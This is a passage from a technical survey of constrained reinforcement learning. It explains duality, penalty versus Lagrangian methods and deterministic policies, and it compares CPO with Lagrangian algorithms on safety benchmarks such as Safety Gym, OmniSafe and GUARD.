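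The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. In the route task, the solid is a line segment with "always short" at one end and "always long" at the other. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, or along a whole edge if there is a tie. A fixed penalty changes the function but not the solid, so the original corners remain the only candidates for a unique optimum. A cost limit cuts through the solid and can create a new corner partway along an edge. The policy that takes the short route a third of the time is at such a corner.

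The starting probabilities μ(s) appear in the equations, so the best feasible policy can depend on where runs begin. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, in which only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives a reward and safety score of 0, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. In the right state, it automatically gets a reward of 1 and a safety score of +1. The average safety score must not be negative. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If three-quarters do, it can move in at most a third of those runs, and if half do, it can always move. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same two states to show that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. Safe runs can offset harmful ones, so a policy that meets a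 limit on average in training may break it when the mix of starting states changes.

### What a zero duality gap does and does not give

For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the minimized bound and the best feasible reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.

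Their proof relies on averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. The result is the occupancy measure of a policy whose cost is at most the average of the two limits and whose reward is the average of the two rewards. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight segment between any two of its points. At any limit where some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, a line touches the graph from above, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier.

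In the route task, the maximum of the Lagrangian at a multiplier of 44.4 is 5.56 + 0.04 × 44.4 = 7.33, which equals the best feasible reward. But the curve is a straight line between limits of 1% and 10%, so limits of 2%, 4% and 9% all have the same optimal multiplier, although their best policies take the short route 11%, 33% and 89% of the time. The multiplier gives the reward lost by tightening the limit, 0.44 per percentage point, but does not determine which of these policies to use.

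Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front", the set of best available trade-offs. This holds for the route task only if we count every policy tied at 44.4. A designer who trained an agent at each of a thousand weights would almost certainly find only the two ends of the front.

Two years later, the same four researchers made the difficulty explicit in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), with the example of a robot that watches two rooms joined by a hallway. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the hallway. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, but no choice of weights singles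 out this policy. If both rooms have weights below 1, the robot spends half its time in the hallway. If one room's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that room forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same. The environment is deterministic, so uncertain outcomes do not cause the problem.

The theorem also has limits. A neural network may not be able to represent the best policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that a flexible enough network can make the resulting loss arbitrarily small, although the effect of a given approximation error on the occupancy measure grows with 1/(1−γ). The gap can also reappear when the designer does not know the transition probabilities and wants the limit to hold for a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025)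 gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Which policy a Lagrangian method leaves behind

The tie affects adaptive multipliers as well. Suppose the multiplier changes after each run by η times the excess cost, and the robot always takes the route that currently scores higher. A run on the short route raises the multiplier by 0.06η on average, and a run on the long route lowers it by 0.03η. The multiplier stays near 44.4 only if the robot takes the short route in one run out of three. Averaged over training, the robot then meets the limit and earns a reward of about 7.33. But when training stops, the robot keeps the route it was last taking, so its crash rate is either 10% on the short route or 1% on the long one.

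A policy that changes gradually can settle on the right mix, depending on the relative speeds of the updates. In a simulation with one state and two actions, Szepesvári found that the policy converged when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two actions when the multiplier changed more slowly. RCPO's proof requires the slower multiplier, which he argues "just cannot work" in such cases. He also says he has not seen a complete analysis of the faster one.

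Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the problem by never freezing the multiplier. They train one policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for each value. In use, the agent keeps measuring how well it meets the limits and adjusting the multiplier, which switches the agent between behaviours. They prove that the agent's long-run average then meets every limit with probability 1, and that its reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible excess in one step. The proof assumes that training finds the best behaviour for every multiplier. In a test where the agent had to occupy four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

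Another option is to average the policies seen during training, but this is difficult. Suppose policy A reaches a certain state in 90% of its runs and policy B reaches it in 10%, never more than once per run. To mix the two evenly, the averaged policy must follow A 90% of the time in that state. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not achieve this, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider the alternative of storing every network from training impractical.

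### The case for deterministic policies

Many designers would rather not randomize at all. Szepesvári notes that choosing at random what each website visitor sees raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability, as does randomizing in autonomous driving. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible but does not explain why a particular visitor got the worse outcome.

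Under the best feasible policy in the route task, a third of the runs have a 10% chance of crashing and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is 4%, but a passenger on one of the riskier runs gains nothing from that. Instead of choosing at random, the robot could follow a fixed schedule and take the short route on every third run. This would make its behaviour predictable but leave the risks as unequal as before. Without such a schedule, the only deterministic policy that meets the limit is to take the long route every time, which earns 6 instead of 7.33. In other tasks, the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

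Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. The linear program finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the task. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarizes the known results for deterministic policies. With one cost limit, finding the best feasible policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. With two or more limits, just finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. With one limit, feasibility is easy to check because minimizing the cost is an unconstrained problem with a deterministic solution.

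The proof that Szepesvári presents turns a problem about maps into a constrained process. Let the states be N towns joined by one-way roads, and let the agent score 1 each time it leaves its starting town. If it returns every N steps, its discounted total is 1/(1−γᴺ). An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly this total. A deterministic policy without memory that visited another town twice before returning would loop forever and never return, so such a policy is feasible only if it visits every town once before returning. Deciding whether a map allows such a tour is an NP-complete problem.

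This kind of hardness applies to finding exact solutions in the worst case. McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of limits and few enough states to list. Its policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible deterministic policy and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen tolerance. The agent tracks how much of its expected-cost budget remains for each possible next state. No comparable guarantee exists for a neural network controlling a robot.

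### Penalizing only the excess

Fixed penalties fail in the route task because they charge for every crash, including those the limit allows. The alternative is to charge only for the amount by which the policy's average exceeds the limit:

J(π) − w × max(0, J_C(π) − d)

For the robot, this score is 6 + 4p as long as p is at most 1/3. Beyond that, each unit increase in p earns 4 but adds 0.09w to the penalty. If w is above 44.4, the best choice is exactly p = 1/3. Weights of 50 and 5,000 therefore have the same solution, and the designer only needs a weight above 44.4. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that a penalty proportional to the excess is exact once its weight is larger than the largest optimal multiplier. This assumes that training finds the global maximum.

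If the penalty is w times the square of the excess, the robot's best policy has a crash rate of 4% plus 22.2/w. A weight of 10,000 gives 4.2%, and no finite weight brings the rate down to 4%. The square of a small excess is tiny, so a little extra reward always outweighs it. But a squared penalty grows quickly when a policy is far over the limit. Gao and colleagues therefore use the square for large excesses, the plain excess for small ones, and an equal blend in between.

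No reward of the ordinary form can express this penalty, because whether a crash should count depends on how often the policy crashes overall. The algorithm has to estimate that rate from a batch of runs, and the estimate is noisy. Suppose each batch has 100 runs. Even if the true crash rate is exactly 4%, the penalty applies in the 37% of batches that contain five or more crashes. If the gradients are otherwise exact, training settles at the crash rate where the penalty applies in a fraction 44.4/w of batches, where w is the penalty's weight. That rate is about 4.4% with a weight of 100. With a weight of 1,000, it is about 1.9%, and the robot earns only 6.4. The range of suitable weights is therefore much narrower in practice than in theory, though larger batches widen it.

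A penalty on excess can become an ordinary reward if the agent's state includes a record of past costs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost of the current run to the state and penalizes each run that goes over the limit. With a large enough weight, every optimal policy meets the limit on expected cost, but it may be too cautious. In the route task, any run with a crash exceeds the limit of 0.04 by 0.96, so a penalty on each run's excess works like a penalty on crashes. The robot switches from always taking the short route to always taking the long one at a weight of 46.3.

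Keeping a record across many runs comes closer to enforcing the limit on expected cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies tasks that continue indefinitely and adds the total excess cost so far, z, to the state. Its penalty function, Φ(z), is zero when z is negative and grows quadratically at first, then linearly, as z rises above zero. At each step the agent receives its normal reward minus the increase in Φ. When these increases are summed, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so over the whole period the agent is penalized only for the excess it ends with. The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier, since a new violation is penalized more when z is already high, but the reward function never changes.

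Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total excess cost and the total reward lost relative to the best policy both grow roughly as √T over T steps. The average excess cost per step therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result covers tasks with few enough states to list, and the agent must know the reward and cost functions in advance.

### What the sweeps of fixed weights measured

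In the 2017 experiments with CPO, its developers compared it with TRPO agents trained with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50 on the shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, where the robot should stay inside a strip, the policies trained with a weight of 1 ignored safety and incurred very large costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable balance between reward and cost without a search over penalty weights.

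The cause is probably different from that of the jump at 44.4 in the route task, although the results look similar. An ant that circles inside the strip earns reward at no cost, so at any weight it scores higher than one that stands still. The agent with a weight of 5 therefore failed to find a good policy that was available to it, probably because an ant that has not yet learned to run incurs costs before it earns much, and a heavy penalty discourages it from trying. An adaptive multiplier that starts at zero delays this penalty. The sweep also tested no weights between 1 and 5, so it shows that guessing a weight is unreliable but not that every fixed weight fails. The same caution applies to the fixed weights in RCPO's torque tests.

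Ramirez and colleagues ran finer sweeps of penalty weights outside reinforcement learning. In one, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of the 20 weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and a weight of 2.15 gave 75% with 74% accuracy. Lagrangian training reached 70% with 84% accuracy, and its multiplier ended at 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight.

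In another test, the goal was a neural network that used about half of its connections. Finding the penalty weight by bisection took seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of that target. Yet accuracy on the training data was 99.97% when the network used only a quarter of its connections and 99.99% when it used half, so removing more connections than required barely reduced accuracy. The need for repeated runs is a stronger argument against fixed penalties when each run takes a lot of time or compute and a wrong weight does real harm.

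### The argument against fixed penalties as a default

Ramirez and colleagues argue from results like these that designers should not use fixed penalties by default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They object to weighted sums of objective and cost, and explicitly exclude from this criticism the older methods that penalize only violations.

Their first argument is mathematical. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. For ε = 0.6, the solution is x = 0.64, where cos x = 0.8, and the optimal multiplier is 0.75. With a fixed weight c, the task is to minimize cos x + c sin x. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which makes sin x lower than the limit requires. At the optimal multiplier of 0.75, the penalized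 objective is highest at the true solution, where it is 1.25, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2.

This failure is more serious than the tie in the route task, but it carries over to reinforcement learning only in part. Choosing x at random, with probability 0.6 of π/2 and 0.4 of 0, would keep the average of sin x at 0.6 and lower the average of cos x to 0.4. Randomizing makes the set of achievable averages convex, which is why flexible policies have no duality gap and the right multiplier at least produces a tie. The cosine example applies more directly to policies that must be deterministic, and to neural networks in general, because they usually end training with a single set of parameters. Even in these cases, the multiplier needs a proportional term or something equivalent to reach the solution.

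The other two arguments apply to reinforcement learning without such qualifications. First, a weight sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth, so a designer who picks a poor weight solves the wrong problem. A poor learning rate for a multiplier makes the solution worse but doesn't change the problem. Second, a weight makes the requirement harder to see. In the route task, lowering the penalty from 45 to 44 has the same effect as raising the crash limit from 1% to 10%, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas a change to the limit is a visible decision that others can question.

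Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to replacing fixed penalties with constraints. A fixed penalty is easy to add to existing training code, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. They agree but reply that an acceptable trade-off is different from meeting a requirement, and that Lagrangian training can reuse most of the same code. A harder objection is that constrained training can oscillate, or fail to converge when each batch gives only a noisy measurement of cost. They answer that this calls for better methods, since a penalized objective is just as noisy and only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight. This reply is only partly convincing, because a fixed weight cannot swing in response to noise and a designer with a deadline has to use existing methods.

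They also concede that a model may meet a limit on its training data and break it in use, and point out that penalties have the same weakness. For an agent, this can happen when the environment or the starting states change. A stated limit does make the failure easier to detect, because it gives a number to check new measurements against.

### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

If the harm has a known price, a fixed penalty is the correct formulation. Suppose reward is in money and a crash causes no damage beyond a repair bill. The table shows average earnings per run after repairs:

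| Repair bill | Always short | Always long | Best policy under the 4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.00 | 5.80 | 6.53 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The limit prevents crashes that are worth paying for when the bill is 20, and permits crashes that aren't worth paying for when the bill is 100. A penalty equal to the bill leads to the best policy in both cases, and that policy is deterministic.

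Penalties also suit soft preferences, such as smoother movement or lower energy use, when no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable. Ramirez and colleagues agree, and also recommend penalties for quantities that only stand in for the real concern and have no clear threshold. A fixed penalty is also useful when a limit may be impossible to meet, because it still gives a compromise, while a multiplier would grow until the agent ignored reward. If training takes little compute, a designer can try many weights, measure the cost of each resulting policy and keep the best one that meets the limit. This is a way to search for deterministic policies under a limit, though it can miss good ones that lie between the corners.

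A limit has an advantage when the designer is unsure how large the penalty for a crash should be. If the right penalty could be anywhere from 20 to 100, it could fall on either side of 44.4. The robot crashes in 10% of runs if the designer sets the penalty below that value and in 1% if the penalty is above it. A limit of 4% at least fixes the crash rate in advance, provided training meets it. It does not protect any individual run, but a rule that forbids crashes altogether would exclude both routes. A designer can also combine the two approaches by subtracting the repair bill from the reward and placing a separate limit on injuries, which have no agreed price.

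## The Safety Gym benchmark: where CPO broke its limits

In 2017 CPO kept average cost close to its limit on five tasks that its developers had chosen. In November 2019 Ray and two colleagues, including CPO's lead developer, Joshua Achiam, published Safety Gym, a larger set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained algorithms, and tested CPO on it. CPO exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task. Two Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within the limit but earned far less reward.

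### Robots, obstacles and random layouts

Each Safety Gym environment combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty. The Point robot slides around on a plane, the Car has two independently driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of marked places, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a marked place. Level 1 environments contain a few things to avoid, and level 2 environments contain many more. The three robots, three tasks and two levels make 18 environments with costs.

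The things to avoid include hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can cross but should not), fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, whatever the robot touches. Ray and colleagues leave the cost limit to the designer. In their tests, they allowed an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact on average. They trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

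The program rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one safe path. This also adds randomness to the cost, because one layout may put several hazards between the robot and its goal while the next leaves the way clear. The limit of 25 applies to the average over layouts, so a feasible policy may exceed it on a difficult layout.

### Return, violation and cost rate

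Ray and colleagues measured the average return of an episode, the average cost of an episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training. To combine results from different environments, they divided each number by the result of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular and simpler relative of TRPO, trained without any regard to cost. For the cost of an episode they compared only the part above the limit:

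violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25)

If PPO's agent has an average cost of 125, a violation of 0.6 means an average cost of 85. Negative values count as zero, so a training run that ends below the limit cannot offset one that ends above it, as it could in the averaged curves from 2017. A method whose cost varies around the limit therefore gets a small positive score, and Ray and colleagues accept any violation "within noise of zero".

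The same violation score can correspond to different costs. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of later results on nearly the same tasks, PPO's agent had an average cost of 56 on Point Goal at level 1 and 159 at level 2. Exceeding the cost limit by 20 would give a violation score of 0.65 at level 1 but only 0.15 at level 2. This may be why CPO's average violation in 2019 was higher at level 1 (0.757) than at level 2 (0.428).

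Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that breaks it. Among agents that meet the limit, one outranks another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The rule follows from the definition of a feasible policy, but it is awkward that a robot that stands still, touches nothing and earns nothing ranks above one that finishes the task with an average cost of 26.

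### The 2019 results

The table gives averages at the end of training, relative to PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
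| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

CPO's return was about a fifth lower than PPO's, and its excess cost, meaning cost above the limit, was about two fifths lower. On Doggo, however, CPO's excess cost was higher than that of PPO, which ignores cost. The constraint still had some effect there, since TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends, exceeded the limit by even more. Compared with TRPO, CPO reduced the average violation by 64% on Point, 60% on Car and 30% on Doggo, but it still exceeded the limit by a wide margin on all three robots.

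The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit on average for every robot, and their cost rates over all of training were less than half of CPO's. However, they lost two thirds to three quarters of PPO's return. At level 2, TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 15% of PPO's return. On Doggo it earned 5% and PPO-Lagrangian earned none, although unconstrained PPO and TRPO had both taught the robot to walk and do its tasks. The Lagrangian agents on Doggo met the limit mainly because they made almost no progress on those tasks.

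It is unclear how much of this loss was unavoidable, because nobody knows the highest return a feasible policy could earn in these environments. Some of the loss came from the algorithms. On the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return, while PPO-Lagrangian kept only 35% under the same limit. TRPO-Lagrangian also violated the limit less.

### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and infer that these environments are harder than those in earlier tests. In his 2021 thesis, Achiam traces the problem to the surrogate cost that CPO constrains. The results indicated that CPO constrained the surrogate correctly, so he concludes that the surrogate itself was wrong, and that policies calculated to be within the cost limit exceeded it when they ran.

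To stay above the limit, CPO has to make errors that mostly point the same way. If the errors were only random, the surrogate would overestimate cost about as often as it underestimated it, and the policy would move back and forth across the limit. Suppose a policy has a cost of 40 per episode and CPO finds a step that should lower this by 15. If the surrogate underestimates the new policy's cost by 15, the true cost remains 40, and the next update can repeat the mistake. CPO computes its multiplier afresh at each update, so it keeps no record that the last correction failed. A Lagrangian method may have equally poor estimates, but its multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost comes down. Ray and colleagues did not test this mechanism, though it would explain why the Lagrangian methods enforced the limit "despite approximation errors".

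Such an error could arise because CPO's theory uses a discounted total, while Ray and colleagues scored the episode total. With γ = 0.99, an algorithm that used discounted advantages to predict changes in the episode total, without conversion, would underestimate the effect of every lasting change in behaviour by a factor of ten.

Batches were also small. Point and Car agents collected 30 episodes per update and Doggo agents 60, compared with about 200 for the ant in 2017. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the average is 7.3 with 30 episodes and 2.8 with 200. With smaller batches, CPO therefore starts each update from a less reliable estimate of the current policy's cost. But the Lagrangian agents learned from batches of the same size and ended near the limit.

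Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. But the ant in the 2017 test came close to meeting its limits without the predictor, so the omission matters only if the other errors were much larger in Safety Gym. Finally, Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each algorithm could do. They used three seeds and no systematic search, so a poor choice of settings for CPO could account for part of the gap.

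### What this means for the theorem

These results do not contradict CPO's theorem, which assumes exact averages and an exact solution to each update, and does not cover undiscounted totals. At ordinary settings, the theorem's bound is also too loose to rule out an average cost of twice the limit.

The 2017 experiments on five tasks supported the claim that CPO, as run in practice, keeps neural networks close to their cost limits. The Safety Gym results show that this claim does not hold in general. Achiam says the outcome surprised him and turned his work in "a different direction", towards the PID multipliers he developed with Stooke and Abbeel.

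### Bullet-Safety-Gym: CPO after a search for settings

About two years after Safety Gym appeared, Gronauer (2022) partly tested some of these explanations with another benchmark, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. He trained CPO and three other constrained algorithms on 16 tasks, including versions of Circle and Gather from the 2017 experiments. For each of these algorithms, he tried nine combinations of settings on each task, with four seeds per combination. Like Ray and colleagues, he ran CPO without the failure predictor. He also combined a discount factor of 0.99 with limits on the undiscounted episode total.

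CPO met the limit on average in 13 of the 16 tasks, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian. The missing predictor and the mismatch between discounted and plain totals therefore do not by themselves make CPO fail, at least on these tasks. Gronauer attributes the improvement to gradually reducing exploration noise, the random variation an agent adds to its actions to try new ones, to zero during training. He thinks a constant level of noise caused CPO's excess costs in Safety Gym. This cannot be the full explanation, because Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym learned to meet the limit without reducing the noise this way.

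His procedure also makes success more likely. He scored the final policy with its noise switched off and ignored violations during training. For each method, he reported the best setting among those that met the limit, and he used the same runs to choose the setting and to score it. Seven of CPO's 13 successes lie within 4% of the limit, and some might fail with new seeds.

The table shows six of the tasks. The first number is the return relative to unconstrained TRPO, and the number in brackets is the cost relative to the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. The last column is Gronauer's version of the Lagrangian baseline from the 2017 CPO paper:

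| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2017 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.33 (0.98) | 0.74 (0.97) | 0.73 (0.92) |
| Ant-Gather | 0.14 (0.57) | 0.11 (0.82) | 0.08 (0.37) |
| Ball-Reach | 0.32 (0.99) | 0.55 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.83) |
| Drone-Reach | 0.08 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.90) |
| Car-Run | 0.21 (1.02) | 0.23 (0.87) | 0.17 (3.94) |
| Drone-Run | 0.35 (0.96) | 0.18 (1.60) | 0.18 (5.72) |

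CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both met the limit in ten tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return in seven of these, CPO in two, and they tied in one. So tuning brought CPO's costs down to the level of TRPO-Lagrangian's, but CPO's return was usually lower. In Safety Gym, CPO had a higher return but broke the limit.

In the 2017 test on Ant-Circle, the baseline failed to control cost when the ant learned to run. Here, with a tuned multiplier rate, the baseline stayed under the limit and got more than twice as much reward as CPO. The two tests used different simulators and limits (10 in 2017, 25 here), but the result strengthens the suspicion that the baseline's rate was badly chosen in the original comparison.

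CPO has an advantage on the Run tasks, where the agent can go far over the limit within a few updates and the algorithm has to cut cost sharply early in training. The 2017 baseline ended at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run tasks, while CPO was never more than 5% over. TRPO-Lagrangian controlled cost on three of the four but ended 60% over the limit on Drone-Run. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, which seems to help when cost rises suddenly.

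Gronauer found that no algorithm had settings that worked well across all tasks. He concluded that comparisons based on a single setting can mislead, and this applies to the 2019 results too.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) adds tasks to Safety Gym in which a robot must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Second-order algorithms, the family of trust-region methods that includes CPO, got lower rewards than other algorithms on the speed tasks, but similar rewards with fewer violations on the navigation tasks.

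OmniSafe's published results allow a closer comparison, with a limit of 25 throughout. Each cell gives the return, with the average cost in brackets:

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 3,099 (14.1) | 3,042 (19.5) | 3,262 (12.1) | 3,140 (12.3) |
| Humanoid, speed | 6,465 (0.2) | 6,551 (59.6) | 6,624 (5.9) | 6,287 (19.5) |
| Walker2d, speed | 2,075 (21.9) | 3,207 (15.0) | 2,982 (13.5) | 3,064 (3.0) |
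| Point Goal 1 | 20.5 (28.8) | 18.5 (23.0) | 13.0 (25.8) | 15.3 (30.6) |
| Point Goal 2 | 2.5 (40.8) | 4.6 (26.0) | 2.0 (41.2) | 2.2 (33.8) |
| Car Goal 1 | 25.5 (43.3) | 27.0 (26.8) | 13.3 (21.7) | 18.7 (23.1) |
| Car Button 1 | 0.8 (37.9) | −0.4 (37.5) | 0.3 (55.5) | −2.0 (43.5) |

On the six speed tasks, CPO and RCPO always met the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each exceeded it on one task. On the eight navigation tasks, which come from Safety Gym, CPO always exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 40. The Lagrangian methods also exceeded it on most of these tasks, with average costs of 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian and about 33 for both PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the 2019 results that Lagrangian methods reliably enforce the limit.

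By the 2019 measures, CPO averages a return of 0.27 and a violation of 0.16 on OmniSafe's navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian has almost the same return, 0.28, but a violation of only 0.03. In 2019, CPO averaged a return of 0.90 and a violation of 0.36 over the Point and Car robots. OmniSafe's set of tasks leaves out Push, but that slight difference can hardly explain why CPO lost most of its return. Differences between implementations probably matter more. If the code behind these results contains the scaling error in OmniSafe's cost gradient, CPO's updates would have alternated between ignoring cost and ignoring reward.

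These figures also suggest why Safety-Gymnasium rated second-order methods favourably in navigation. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight navigation tasks and had a lower average cost. The benefit may come from TRPO's policy update, which CPO shares, rather than from how CPO enforces the limit.

The pattern across tasks is more trustworthy than any single comparison, because individual results are uncertain. CPO's cost of 37.9 on Car Button 1 has a standard deviation of 27, and PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 41.2 on Point Goal 2 has a standard deviation of 61.

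Safety-Gymnasium also includes tasks in which several agents jointly control one robot, each moving some of its joints. On seven such speed tasks, a multi-agent Lagrangian method exceeded an average cost of 25 once, reaching 59.7 on the Swimmer robot. A multi-agent version of CPO exceeded 25 on three tasks, but by at most 7.5.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares algorithms on practical planning problems from operations research instead of robot tasks. It counts how often each algorithm is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower violation. TRPO-Lagrangian was often efficient. CPO was efficient less often and never came out best, which the paper attributes to CPO's cautious updates. The criticism of CPO in Safety Gym was the opposite, that it was not cautious enough. Using a multiplier does not guarantee success either,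 since DDPG-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method that learns from stored old data, was efficient only once.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports results closer to those of 2019. On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPO and RCPO earned relatively high returns, but their costs stayed near or above the limit for much of training. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit. The paper uses these methods as baselines for its own algorithm, so there was less reason to tune them carefully. It also classes RCPO as a variant of CPO, although RCPO is a Lagrangian method, so its results do not separate CPO from the Lagrangian approach.

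Across these suites, the Lagrangian methods have usually offered a better combination of return and cost than CPO, with TRPO-Lagrangian the most consistent. CPO's violations were severe in 2019, moderate in OmniSafe's navigation tasks, and mostly absent from the speed tasks and from Gronauer's tuned runs.

### When the limit is zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set the limit to zero instead of 25. Its suite has eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms, and obstacles called ghosts that slowly pursue the robot. All algorithms shared the same TRPO foundation, with the settings specific to each one tuned. CPO kept its reward close to that of unconstrained TRPO but struggled to learn safe behaviour with complex robots and on a task where the robot chases moving targets. Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs overall but gave up more reward. This matches the 2019 ranking,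 although none of these methods reached zero cost.

When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian method's ordinary update rule can never lower the multiplier, because costs are never negative and the measured cost therefore can't fall below the limit. The penalty keeps growing as long as the agent makes any unsafe contact. This probably contributed to both the low costs and the low rewards. With the robot arms, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward.

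In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) also used a limit of zero but found that CPO often ended with low cost and poor reward, almost the reverse of its behaviour in GUARD. Their result is closer to what CPO's rules imply. With a limit of zero, a policy with any unsafe contacts is over the limit, and CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward unless one small step can remove them all. It is not clear why Zhao and colleagues saw high rewards instead, but differences in implementation may again be responsible.

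Wagner and colleagues also prove that recovery steps can permanently keep an agent from good behaviour. In their example, the agent can earn a reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action, earning the full reward at no cost. But while the agent still sometimes takes the dangerous action, entering more often raises its expected cost, so no recovery step will make it enter more often. If it starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the best possible reward, even after it learns to act safely there.

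They also object more broadly to the limit of 25 itself. They argue that no positive number of unsafe contacts is acceptable where any one of them is a catastrophe, and that a positive limit is just another setting to tune. That is right for a robot that works beside people, but crossing a painted circle in a simulator is not a catastrophe, and a small average may be a sensible target for minor harms. Achiam accepts a related limitation in his thesis, where he describes Safety Gym's hazards as crude stand-ins for real ones and considers the benchmark useful for judging learning algorithms, but not whether a particular system is safe to deploy.

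## C-TRPO and other attempts to keep every update within the limit

In CPO, the cost limit affects an update only if the update would otherwise cross it. CPO then moves the policy right up to the limit, where a small error in the surrogate is enough to violate the limit. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) proposed Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which changes the measure of distance between policies so that a candidate policy counts as further away when its expected cost is close to the limit. In the ideal version of the method, a trust region of any finite size contains only feasible policies.

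### A distance that grows near the limit

CPO measures distance by the average KL divergence, which does not depend on cost. C-TRPO adds a second term with a weight β:

D_C = D̄_KL + β·D_φ

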